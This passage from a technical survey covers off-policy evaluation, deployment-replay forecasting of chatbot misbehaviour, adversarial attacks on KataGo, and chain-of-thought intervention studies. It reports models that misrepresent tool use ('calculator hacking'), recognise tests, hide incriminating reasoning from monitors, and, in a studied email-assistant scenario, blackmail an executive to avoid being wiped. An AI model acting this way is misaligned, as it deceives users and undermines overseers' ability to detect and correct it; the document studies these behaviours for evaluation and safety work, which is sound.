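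Tests on recorded data are still much cheaper and safer than either alternative. They use real sensor images and can include dangerous scenes that nobody would stage with a real car. But measuring how often a planner makes mistakes in real traffic requires testing it on the road.

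## Predicting deployed behaviour from records

Testing a new driving policy on the road puts people at risk, but its developer usually has records of an older policy in use. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate the return a different policy would get. It is meant to account for how the new policy's actions would change the states that follow, whereas open-loop driving tests only score those actions on recorded states.

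### Reweighting recorded runs

Let b be the policy that produced the records and π the new policy. The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probability of each action and of each next state. The starting state and the next states depend on the environment in the same way under both policies, so these terms cancel when we divide the run's probability under π by its probability under b. This leaves the run's importance weight,

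w = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ),

where Πₜ multiplies over all steps. A run that is three times as likely under the new policy counts three times. Averaging w times the return over the recorded runs gives an estimate that is correct on average, without any model of the environment. But b must give some probability to every action that π might take in the states π reaches. If b never goes north, no weight can make up for the missing runs.

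Suppose b goes left or right with equal probability and π goes left 70% of the time. Each step to the left multiplies the weight by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each step to the right multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Under b, the average factor is 1 and the average squared factor is

0.5 × 1.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 1.16.

Over 50 steps, the average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is 1.16⁵⁰, or about 1,670. Dividing the number of recorded runs by the average squared weight gives a standard approximation of how many runs of the new policy would be equally informative. For 10,000 recorded runs, the result is about six.

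The two policies differ only slightly at each step, but the differences add up over a run. The new policy goes left about 35 times in 50 steps, and only about one in 300 recorded runs goes left at least that often. A recorded run with 25 steps each way has a weight of only 0.013. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of runs keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns, but a few heavily weighted runs still dominate it. Researchers call this problem the "curse of horizon" because the variance can grow exponentially with the length of a run (Chen, 2024, *The Effect of State-visitation Mismatch on Off-policy Performance*).

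### Three ways around the curse of horizon

One way to avoid long products is to weight individual steps instead of whole runs. Let d(s, a) be the new policy's share of visits to each pair of state and action, and μ(s, a) the pair's share of the records, suitably discounted. Then

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of r · d(s, a)/μ(s, a) over the recorded steps.

If left and right both always lead to the same next state in the example, this ratio is 1.4 or 0.6 at every step. Its average square stays at 1.16 however long the run is, so 10,000 records of a given step have an effective sample size of about 8,600.

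The new policy has not run yet, so its visits are unknown. Chen describes a family of methods called DICE, for distribution correction estimation, that learn the ratio of the new policy's visits to the recorded visits from the records, even if nobody knows which policy produced them. This is possible because, apart from discounting, a policy's visits to a state equal its starts there plus its arrivals from other states. The records must include every state-action pair that the new policy visits, but they need not contain its complete runs.

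This advantage disappears if the state includes the whole past, as it does in a conversation. Only one sequence of actions can then lead to each state, so the visitation ratio is again the product of all the action ratios.

Doubly robust estimates combine importance weights with learned values. They start from the learned value of the starting state, V̂(s₀), and use the records to correct its errors:

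V̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ wₜ [rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)], averaged over the recorded runs.

Here wₜ is the product of the action ratios up to step t, and V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the new policy's actions. Take a single step where the true values are 0.7 for left and 0.5 for right, but Q̂ is 0.8 for left. The new policy goes left with probability 0.7, so the learned value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Half the recorded runs go left, and each contributes a correction of 1.4 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.14. The average correction over all runs is −0.07, and adding it to 0.71 gives the true value of 0.64.

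The doubly robust estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the learned values Q̂ are correct. Accurate values also reduce the variance, because the corrections are smaller. But if the records lack an action, they can't be used to correct Q̂ for that action, and the weights can still become very large in long runs.

Engineers can evaluate a new policy without importance weights by running it inside a world model trained on the records. The model must be accurate for the actions the new policy takes, including any that the old policy rarely took. Where the records have gaps, the model still produces predictions, but they are extrapolations and may be wrong.

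### Language model agents in a learned world model

In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built such a simulator for language models that carry out multi-step tasks. The tasks were answering questions with a search tool, doing simulated science experiments, tidying a simulated household and shopping on a simulated website. For each setting, they had 256 to 744 recorded runs by other agents, of which only 3.5% to 12.5% succeeded.

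In the simulator, the agent chooses an action, the world model generates a compact numerical version of the next observation, and the agent chooses again. The agent's action probabilities also steer the generated observations towards situations that fit its behaviour. To produce policies of varying quality, the researchers replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They ran each version in the real environment and compared its score with the simulator's prediction.

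The simulator ranked the versions well. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, averaged 0.82 over six comparisons. But the predicted scores were far too high:

| Task | Actual score, no random actions | Predicted | Actual score, all random actions | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| Science experiments | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
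| Household, first agent | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| Household, second agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| Shopping | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

An agent that acted entirely at random in the household failed all 72 real attempts, yet its predicted score was as high as 0.778. A developer could use these predictions to choose which agent to test first, but not to decide whether any agent is good enough to release. The paper's detailed procedure appears to score a simulated run by its closest resemblance to successful recorded runs, which would help explain why the predictions can't be read as success rates.

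The rankings are also less certain than the average suggests. Five of the six comparisons involved only five versions of one agent, which differed only in how often they acted at random. With the second household agent, the rank correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across random seeds. Liu and colleagues also found that the world model's prediction errors on held-back records did not consistently indicate how well it would evaluate agents.

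Methods that used importance weights did much worse. The trajectory weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and one doubly robust estimate reached about 6 × 10²⁰ for a score that can't exceed 1. However, the comparison put these methods at a disadvantage because the recorded agents always chose their most likely output. Their true probability of producing anything else was zero, so the researchers had to substitute the underlying language model's probabilities. Many deployed systems would pose a similar problem.

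### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Developers of chatbots have another kind of record, the conversations that users had with earlier models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave. Their method has four steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
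2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another language model to check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools or producing hateful content.
4. After release, apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, with account identifiers removed. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

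The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before, were right in seven.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared replay with assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average by their main statistical measure. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at GPT-5.4's results, though they had improved the method after the model's release.

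The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better prediction.

Replay has an advantage over artificial tests, which models can often recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of both real and replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material from traditional evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it behaves with users.

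Outside researchers can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private conversations.

### When the new model would have led the conversation elsewhere

In a replayed conversation, the old model wrote every reply except the last, so the forecast measures the new model's behaviour in the states the old model visited. Suppose the new model reinforces a user's delusion in 10% of its replies in conversations that have turned to that subject, and never in others. If such conversations account for 1% of the old model's messages, the forecast is 0.1%. But if the new model's warmer replies keep those conversations going until they account for 3% of its messages, the actual rate is 0.3%.

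Williams and colleagues estimated the size of this effect once GPT-5.4 was in use. They used the same replay software to have GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations that GPT-5.2 had led and in its own earlier conversations. This comparison captures differences in where the two models take conversations and any changes in what users ask. Without the errors from the replay software, the largest forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Larger errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live product.

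That is encouraging for small changes from one version to the next. But Williams and colleagues warn that replay may not work as well after a large change in a model's capabilities. For example, if a new tool lets users hand over a whole project, old conversations will contain few requests of that kind. The researchers also tried simulating several turns, but preliminary experiments showed no meaningful improvement.

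Replay is harder for coding agents, whose actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the results of the agent's commands, with access to the original run, a copy of the code and examples of past results. When a judge model was shown a real run and a simulated one, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original run gives the simulating model less useful information the further the new agent departs from it.

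OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this kind of simulation to more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for more serious misbehaviour. The flags were based on the models' written reasoning, and the card reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there, so part of the drop could come from misbehaviour being harder to detect. OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about use inside the company, since outside users bring different tasks.

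The same card describes tests in which a simulated user responds to each of the model's replies in conversations about mental health, emotional dependence or self-harm. The evaluators check every reply, not only the last. Because the conversation depends on the model's replies, these tests can reach states that the old model's conversations never did. But OpenAI deliberately made the simulated users difficult, so the failure rates do not indicate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

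Replay can miss rare failures even if the conversations are perfectly representative. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### Waymo's driverless record

Records of a policy's own use avoid the mismatch between old and new policies, at least until the software changes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has one of the longest such records. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles and cautions that the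 result depends on the method of comparison. A reduction of 82%, or 841 crashes, implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. If crashes are independent, chance would typically change a count of 185 by no more than about 27 in either direction, so it can't explain the gap.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study also favours Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The average may not hold everywhere, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception.

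Crash statistics leave out mistakes that end without a crash. If a driverless car entered a stretch of road closed for construction and got out without hitting anything, the statistics would not include that mistake.

A long record can put an upper limit on how often a failure occurs under the conditions in which the record was made. If a particular kind of failure never happens in n miles, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n per mile, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. For 271 million miles, the limit is about one failure per 90 million miles.

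The same record may contain very little evidence about one rare state. If a car meets a certain kind of closure once in ten million miles, the whole record would contain about 27 encounters. Even if the cars handled all 27 correctly, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure in such an encounter would be about 10%. If there were only three encounters and the cars handled them all correctly, the limit would be 63%.

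The limit per mile also holds only while the mix of roads stays the same. If the company moves to roads where such closures are more frequent, failures can become more common even though the policy has not changed.

These limits also assume that encounters are independent. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so 27 encounters at one closure provide less evidence than 27 at different ones. For the same reason, a single unusual closure can cause several failures within hours. Because developers update their software, some of the recorded miles come from older policies, which may have acted differently in states that the current policy has not yet reached.

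If a car drove into a closure, it might have done so because it had reached a state that was rare in training, but the mistake alone would not prove that. An out-of-date map, a sensor error or a badly designed rule for closures could produce the same behaviour in a situation the car had met many times. To distinguish these causes, investigators would need to know how often similar closures appeared in training and what the car detected at the time. Engineers can also stage many closures on a test track or in a simulator to measure how cars respond, without driving millions of miles to find each one.

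## Opponents that steer a policy into states it handles badly

A state that a car reaches once in ten million miles adds little to its crash rate unless someone deliberately causes that state to occur more often. In a game, the opponent's moves help determine the next state, so an opponent can make the policy reach a rare state often.

J(π, ρ) is the expected return of a policy π against an opponent ρ. Ordinary tests average J over the usual opponents, while a worst-case test searches for the ρ that minimizes J. Suppose a program loses whenever a certain pattern appears on the board and wins otherwise, and the pattern appears in one ordinary game in a thousand. The program wins 99.9% of its ordinary games, but only 3% against an opponent that produces the pattern in 97% of games. The first section's bound, that errors in use are at most C times errors in the test, still holds, but C is now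 970.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures worst-case weakness by exploitability, the average amount each player could gain by switching to the best reply to the other players' fixed policies. Exploitability is zero only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing policy alone. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player that picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each breaks even against an opponent that picks all three moves equally often. But an opponent that always picks paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, a gain of 0.25 per game.

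A computer can find the best reply to a policy exactly in small games. In large ones, researchers freeze the policy (the "victim") and train an opponent (the "adversary") against it. Once the victim is fixed, its moves are part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning works. The adversary's score is only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because a better adversary may exist.

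### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries for 20 million steps to beat simulated robots. Other researchers had trained those robots for at least 680 million steps against past versions of their opponents. The adversaries could observe the robots' actions but not their weights, and they earned reward only for winning.

In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over, often without being touched. In a sumo contest, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than normal opponents against two other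 victims.

To test whether the adversary's posture caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner by replacing the runner's observations of its opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. Against the normal blocker, this masked runner lost 78% of games instead of 47%, but against the adversary it won 99%. The runner could still run well, so the failure came from how its network responded to its observations of the adversary.

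Unfamiliar behaviour alone was usually not enough to cause this. In the runner and sumo contests, an opponent that moved at random and one that exerted no force each won less than 1% of games. Someone who tested the victims in those contests with only arbitrary opponents like these would have concluded that they were robust. But in a penalty shootout, the same two opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games.

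Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. It obstructed the runner more physically, by lying where the runner would trip over it. The extra training may therefore have removed the original confusion but left another weakness.

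### The attack on KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their contests, so limited skill might have explained their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move.

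The adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played against an early, weak version of KataGo, then faced stronger versions and deeper search as it started to win.

The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule about passing and trained again, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The second adversary, playing with 600 visits, had these results against the original KataGo:

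| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs.

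### Groups that form a ring

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but does not. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

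In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, suggests that the network may count liberties by working along a group in every direction until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly, and a ring with six liberties might be counted as having 18. This shortcut works in more than 99.9% of natural games, and even where it is wrong, the ring is often safe anyway. Self-play therefore did little to train the network to use a more complicated rule.

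The explanation is a conjecture, but Wang and colleagues found some support for it inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in only one of them. The network's activity differed sharply between the two positions in a few places, and later training on ring positions changed its activity in similar places.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and, without help from a computer, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Other players have since used it to beat several more leading programs. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against one of these, Leela Zero, without having trained against it.

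### Three defences and the next attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions, at first 0.08%. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After more training, it won 47% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against later versions of this defence and against two defences of their own:

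| Defended program | New adversary's method | Program's visits | Adversary's training, relative to the program's | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Unneeded gift of stones | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| More positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
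| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. It played as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made that illegal. KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and the latest ring attack to its training. By May 2024, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

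In their own first defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary against the program and training the program against that adversary. After nine rounds, the program could beat all the earlier adversaries but not the newest one. A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions also won most games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. The defended program was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the version it started from when both used 4,096 visits.

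For the other defence, the researchers tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer and might handle large shapes poorly. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but it was also vulnerable to ring attacks. Training the adversary took more computation than training the program, but only because the program's training was unusually short.

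Tseng and colleagues point out that even an amateur could avoid these losses almost every time by taking over at the right moment. To beat a ring attack, for example, the amateur only has to capture the group inside the ring in time. The defended programs therefore still make mistakes that people wouldn't, however well they play on average.

### Evidence since 2025

Network design may still matter. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers and trained on a million human games. In a 2025 version, they started 720 games from positions that already contained a ring. The original ring adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed network in 23.9%. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's earlier defences had also looked good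 against old adversaries. KataGo itself moved to transformers in 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis company, reports significantly stronger analysis as a result, but that is evidence about ordinary positions.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) studies attackers that tamper with a policy's observations instead of playing against it. The researchers ran 432 versions of one attack against six defences and picked out the strongest 5% against each defence. These lists overlapped little, so a fixed set of attacks can give misleading results, and a tester has to tune the attack to each defence separately.

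Results from other games suggest that training can reduce exploitability without removing it. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), adversaries trained against a Liar's Poker program won less against its later versions, but still won about 0.25 units per round. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a policy trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all the policies trained with an opponent.

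In cooperative games, testing a policy with the worst possible partner reveals little, because that partner can refuse to help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) looks for adversaries that expose a weakness without such sabotage. In a coin-collecting game, a policy that scored 240 with its training partner scored 4.6 with one of these adversaries, because it had come to rely on both players moving clockwise around each other.

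### What the losses reveal

These losses may reflect a deep gap in what KataGo learned. It may judge whether a group is safe by a shortcut that matches the correct rule only in the positions self-play usually reaches, much as the maze agents used their location in place of a signal. That would explain why separately trained programs share the weakness and why fixing it for one kind of ring leaves them vulnerable to others. The masked runner differs because it already had the skill it needed and performed badly only when it could see the adversary.

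Alternatively, the losses may matter only where someone can search for the bad states and reach them. Wang and colleagues needed a frozen copy of KataGo and over 2,200 GPU-days, and they knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses since the program's release in 2019. For someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games, rings are too rare to matter much. But after one successful search, people could carry out the attack by hand, including against programs whose networks they had no access to.

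## Language models continuing their own text or inserted text

An adversary has to play many moves to steer KataGo into a ring position, but anyone who can edit the text a language model is continuing can create an unusual state directly. Researchers do this to find out which parts of a model's written reasoning affect its actions, and whether it recovers from mistakes. The results depend partly on whether the inserted text resembles what the model would have written itself.

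### Text as the state

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this process in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and adding that token produces the next state. If x is the prompt and y₁, …, y_T are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is

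π(y|x) = Πₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The visitation distribution then records how often the model reaches each unfinished text.

A robot that strays into the northern row can leave it again, but a language model can't delete a token. It can only write a correction, and the mistake stays in the state. The original question also stays in the state, so the model often still has the information it needs to answer correctly.

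Zhao and colleagues use this description to separate two reasons a model may fail to produce a good answer. It may rarely reach the unfinished text that would lead to the answer, or it may reach that text and then give the right next token too little probability. For example, a model may be able to finish a proof that already includes a certain lemma, but rarely write that lemma itself.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls inserted text on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. Text may be off-policy because a tester composed it or copied it from another context, so a sentence that the model wrote in one response can be off-policy in another.

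"Plausibly" can't simply mean "with high probability", because any particular long sentence is improbable. If the model gives each token in a 20-token sentence a probability of 50%, the sentence has a probability of about one in a million, although nothing in it is unusual. The boundary between plausible and implausible text is a matter of judgement, like the threshold α for on-trajectory states.

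### Risk on fixed responses and on the model's own

Many safety tests use fixed responses from a dataset instead of letting the model write its own. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, defines a risk for each case. Let ℓ(x, y) be the harm of response y to prompt x, on a scale from 0 to L. The on-policy risk is the average harm when the model writes y, and the off-policy risk is the average harm when y comes from the dataset. If the prompts are the same in both cases, the two risks differ by at most

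2L · TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the model's responses and the dataset's, averaged over prompts. It ranges from 0 to 1, and Schaul and colleagues use the same measure for policy churn. Because ℓ is never negative, the bound also holds without the factor of 2.

Suppose a request is ambiguous, and guessing what the user meant causes a harm of 1 while asking a question causes none. If the model guesses 30% of the time and 90% of the dataset's responses are guesses, the distance is 0.6. The risks are 0.3 and 0.9, so they differ by 0.6, the most this distance allows. If the harm were equally common in guesses and questions, the two risks would be equal, even though the distance would still be 0.6.

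In Razeghi's definition, the off-policy risk doesn't depend on the model, because the dataset supplies both the prompts and the responses. Many real tests instead check which of two responses a model rates more highly. A model may rate the better response more highly and still tend to write the worse one, and the bound doesn't cover that difference. The bound also assumes fixed prompts, but in a conversation later prompts depend on earlier replies. Forecasts from replayed user traffic have the same problem.

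### Inserted and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In the main scenario, a model works as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. From each of four models, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. For each sentence in a chain, they kept the text before it and let the model write 100 new continuations, a procedure called resampling. They needed many because a model can act differently each time it continues the same text.

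To measure a sentence's effect, the researchers compared outcomes when the sentence was present with outcomes when the model wrote something different in its place. But a model may write the same idea again a few sentences later, which hides the effect of removing it. So they also resampled repeatedly until they had runs in which the idea never reappeared, and analyzed only those.

By this stricter measure, statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, and they usually disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. By the simpler measure, every kind of sentence had been roughly equally important.

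The researchers then tested sentences that might deter a model from blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from the same model's other runs. For an on-policy comparison, they had the model write many candidate sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. They classified the immediate effect by comparing the 128 characters on either side of the sentence:

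| Source of the sentence | No effect, blackmail | Acknowledged, same plan, blackmail | Plan changed, blackmail | No effect, whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, inserted sentences from the same model's other runs had no effect about as often as handwritten ones. This suggests that a sentence's fit with the preceding text matters more than who wrote it. The resampled sentences may also have been more specific, since the model wrote them for that exact place, and the experiment doesn't separate specificity from plausibility.

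The differences in final behaviour were larger. Inserted off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little on average, whereas some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated it. But in this scenario, inserted sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones did. The models may often have returned to their earlier plan after an inserted sentence, which a 128-character window would miss.

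A test with inserted text can therefore underestimate a cause's effect. Suppose that doubt that the model wrote itself would lower the rate of blackmail from 60% to 20%, but the model ignores or overrides inserted doubt in three runs out of four. The measured rate is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, a drop of 10 percentage points instead of 40.

Text from a different context can still strongly influence a model if it fits well enough. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of that chain into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the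 increase was usually gradual. The bias built up because no single sentence was strange enough to make the model start again.

### Correct answers after long detours

Inserted text might seem to matter little if we look only at final answers. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) collected chains of thought from nine models on 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic. They changed each chain at one of five points and had the same model continue it eight times. The seven kinds of change included a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything written so far.

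On nearly all problems, most models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. However, the researchers kept only problems that every model could already solve, so the results provide little evidence about recovery on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

Recovery depended more on the ability of the model continuing the text than on which model had written it. At one point in the chain, a small 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on 65% of problems when it continued its own changed text, while QwQ-32B, a larger model, recovered on 97% when it took over the small model's text. The walking robots that Lan and colleagues tested had mostly failed at such handovers. Capable language models are trained on text by many writers, so another model's reasoning may be a familiar kind of state for them even if they would not have produced it.

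Recovery often took a lot of extra text. These are the changes in the length of the reasoning for five of the models, not counting the inserted part:

| Model | Correct step from another model | Wrong step | Wikipedia paragraph | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14% | +32% | +665% | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1% | +10% | +54% | −62% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +6% | +9% | +53% | −22% |
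| QwQ-32B | +8% | +16% | +167% | −44% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +404% | +390% | +625% | +331% |

Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much after a correct step as after no change. For this model, most of the extra length seems to come from resuming in the middle of a reasoning chain rather than from dealing with an error. In the other four models, irrelevant text caused far more extra writing than a wrong step did.

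Paraphrasing preserved the meaning but lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. von Recum and colleagues trace this to the removal of many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". The models continued in the confident style of the paraphrased text, expressing doubt in fewer than 8% of sentences, compared with about 15% in unchanged chains. After most other changes, doubt rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

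To test whether doubt helps models recover, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each change in the logic problems. This raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the change was the start of an unrelated chain, inserted a tenth of the way through. It raised the rate by less than one point when the change was a wrong step at the same point, perhaps because the models already recovered well from wrong steps.

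### When a broken format changes the answer

Inserted text can also make a model's reasoning appear more important than it is. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a model that follows a group conversation and chooses whether to speak or stay silent. The model, Qwen3-8B, can answer with or without a chain of thought. When they cut its reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of its choices changed, but this doesn't establish that those choices depended on the missing half.

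But when Mendi and Bent replaced the reasoning with filler of the same length that contained no argument for either choice, 40.3% of the choices changed, nearly all from silence to speech. Without its usual reasoning, this model speaks at almost every opportunity, including 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasons normally. The filler broke the usual format and pushed the model towards this behavior.

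The filler is a control for this effect. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning led to 12.6 percentage points fewer changes than filler did, so the content mattered. But this difference ranged from −7 to +11 points across six further versions of the model that Mendi and Bent trained by reinforcement learning.

The direction of the bias depends on how the model responds to unfamiliar text. If the model ignores or corrects the text, the test understates the effect of the same idea in the model's own reasoning. If the text disrupts how the model normally works, the test overstates the importance of whatever the tester removed. Resampling avoids much of the problem, but it needs many continuations and can't test ideas that the model would never write.

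### Exposure bias and self-recovery

Language models normally learn to predict the next token in text that people or other models wrote. In use, they continue their own text, which may contain mistakes that the training text did not. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A behaviour clone has the same problem when it drifts away from the expert's states. Many researchers expected exposure bias to make long texts get steadily worse.

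In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure exposure bias by training a model on Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue openings from real articles and openings it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better, and the advantage should have grown with the length of the opening.

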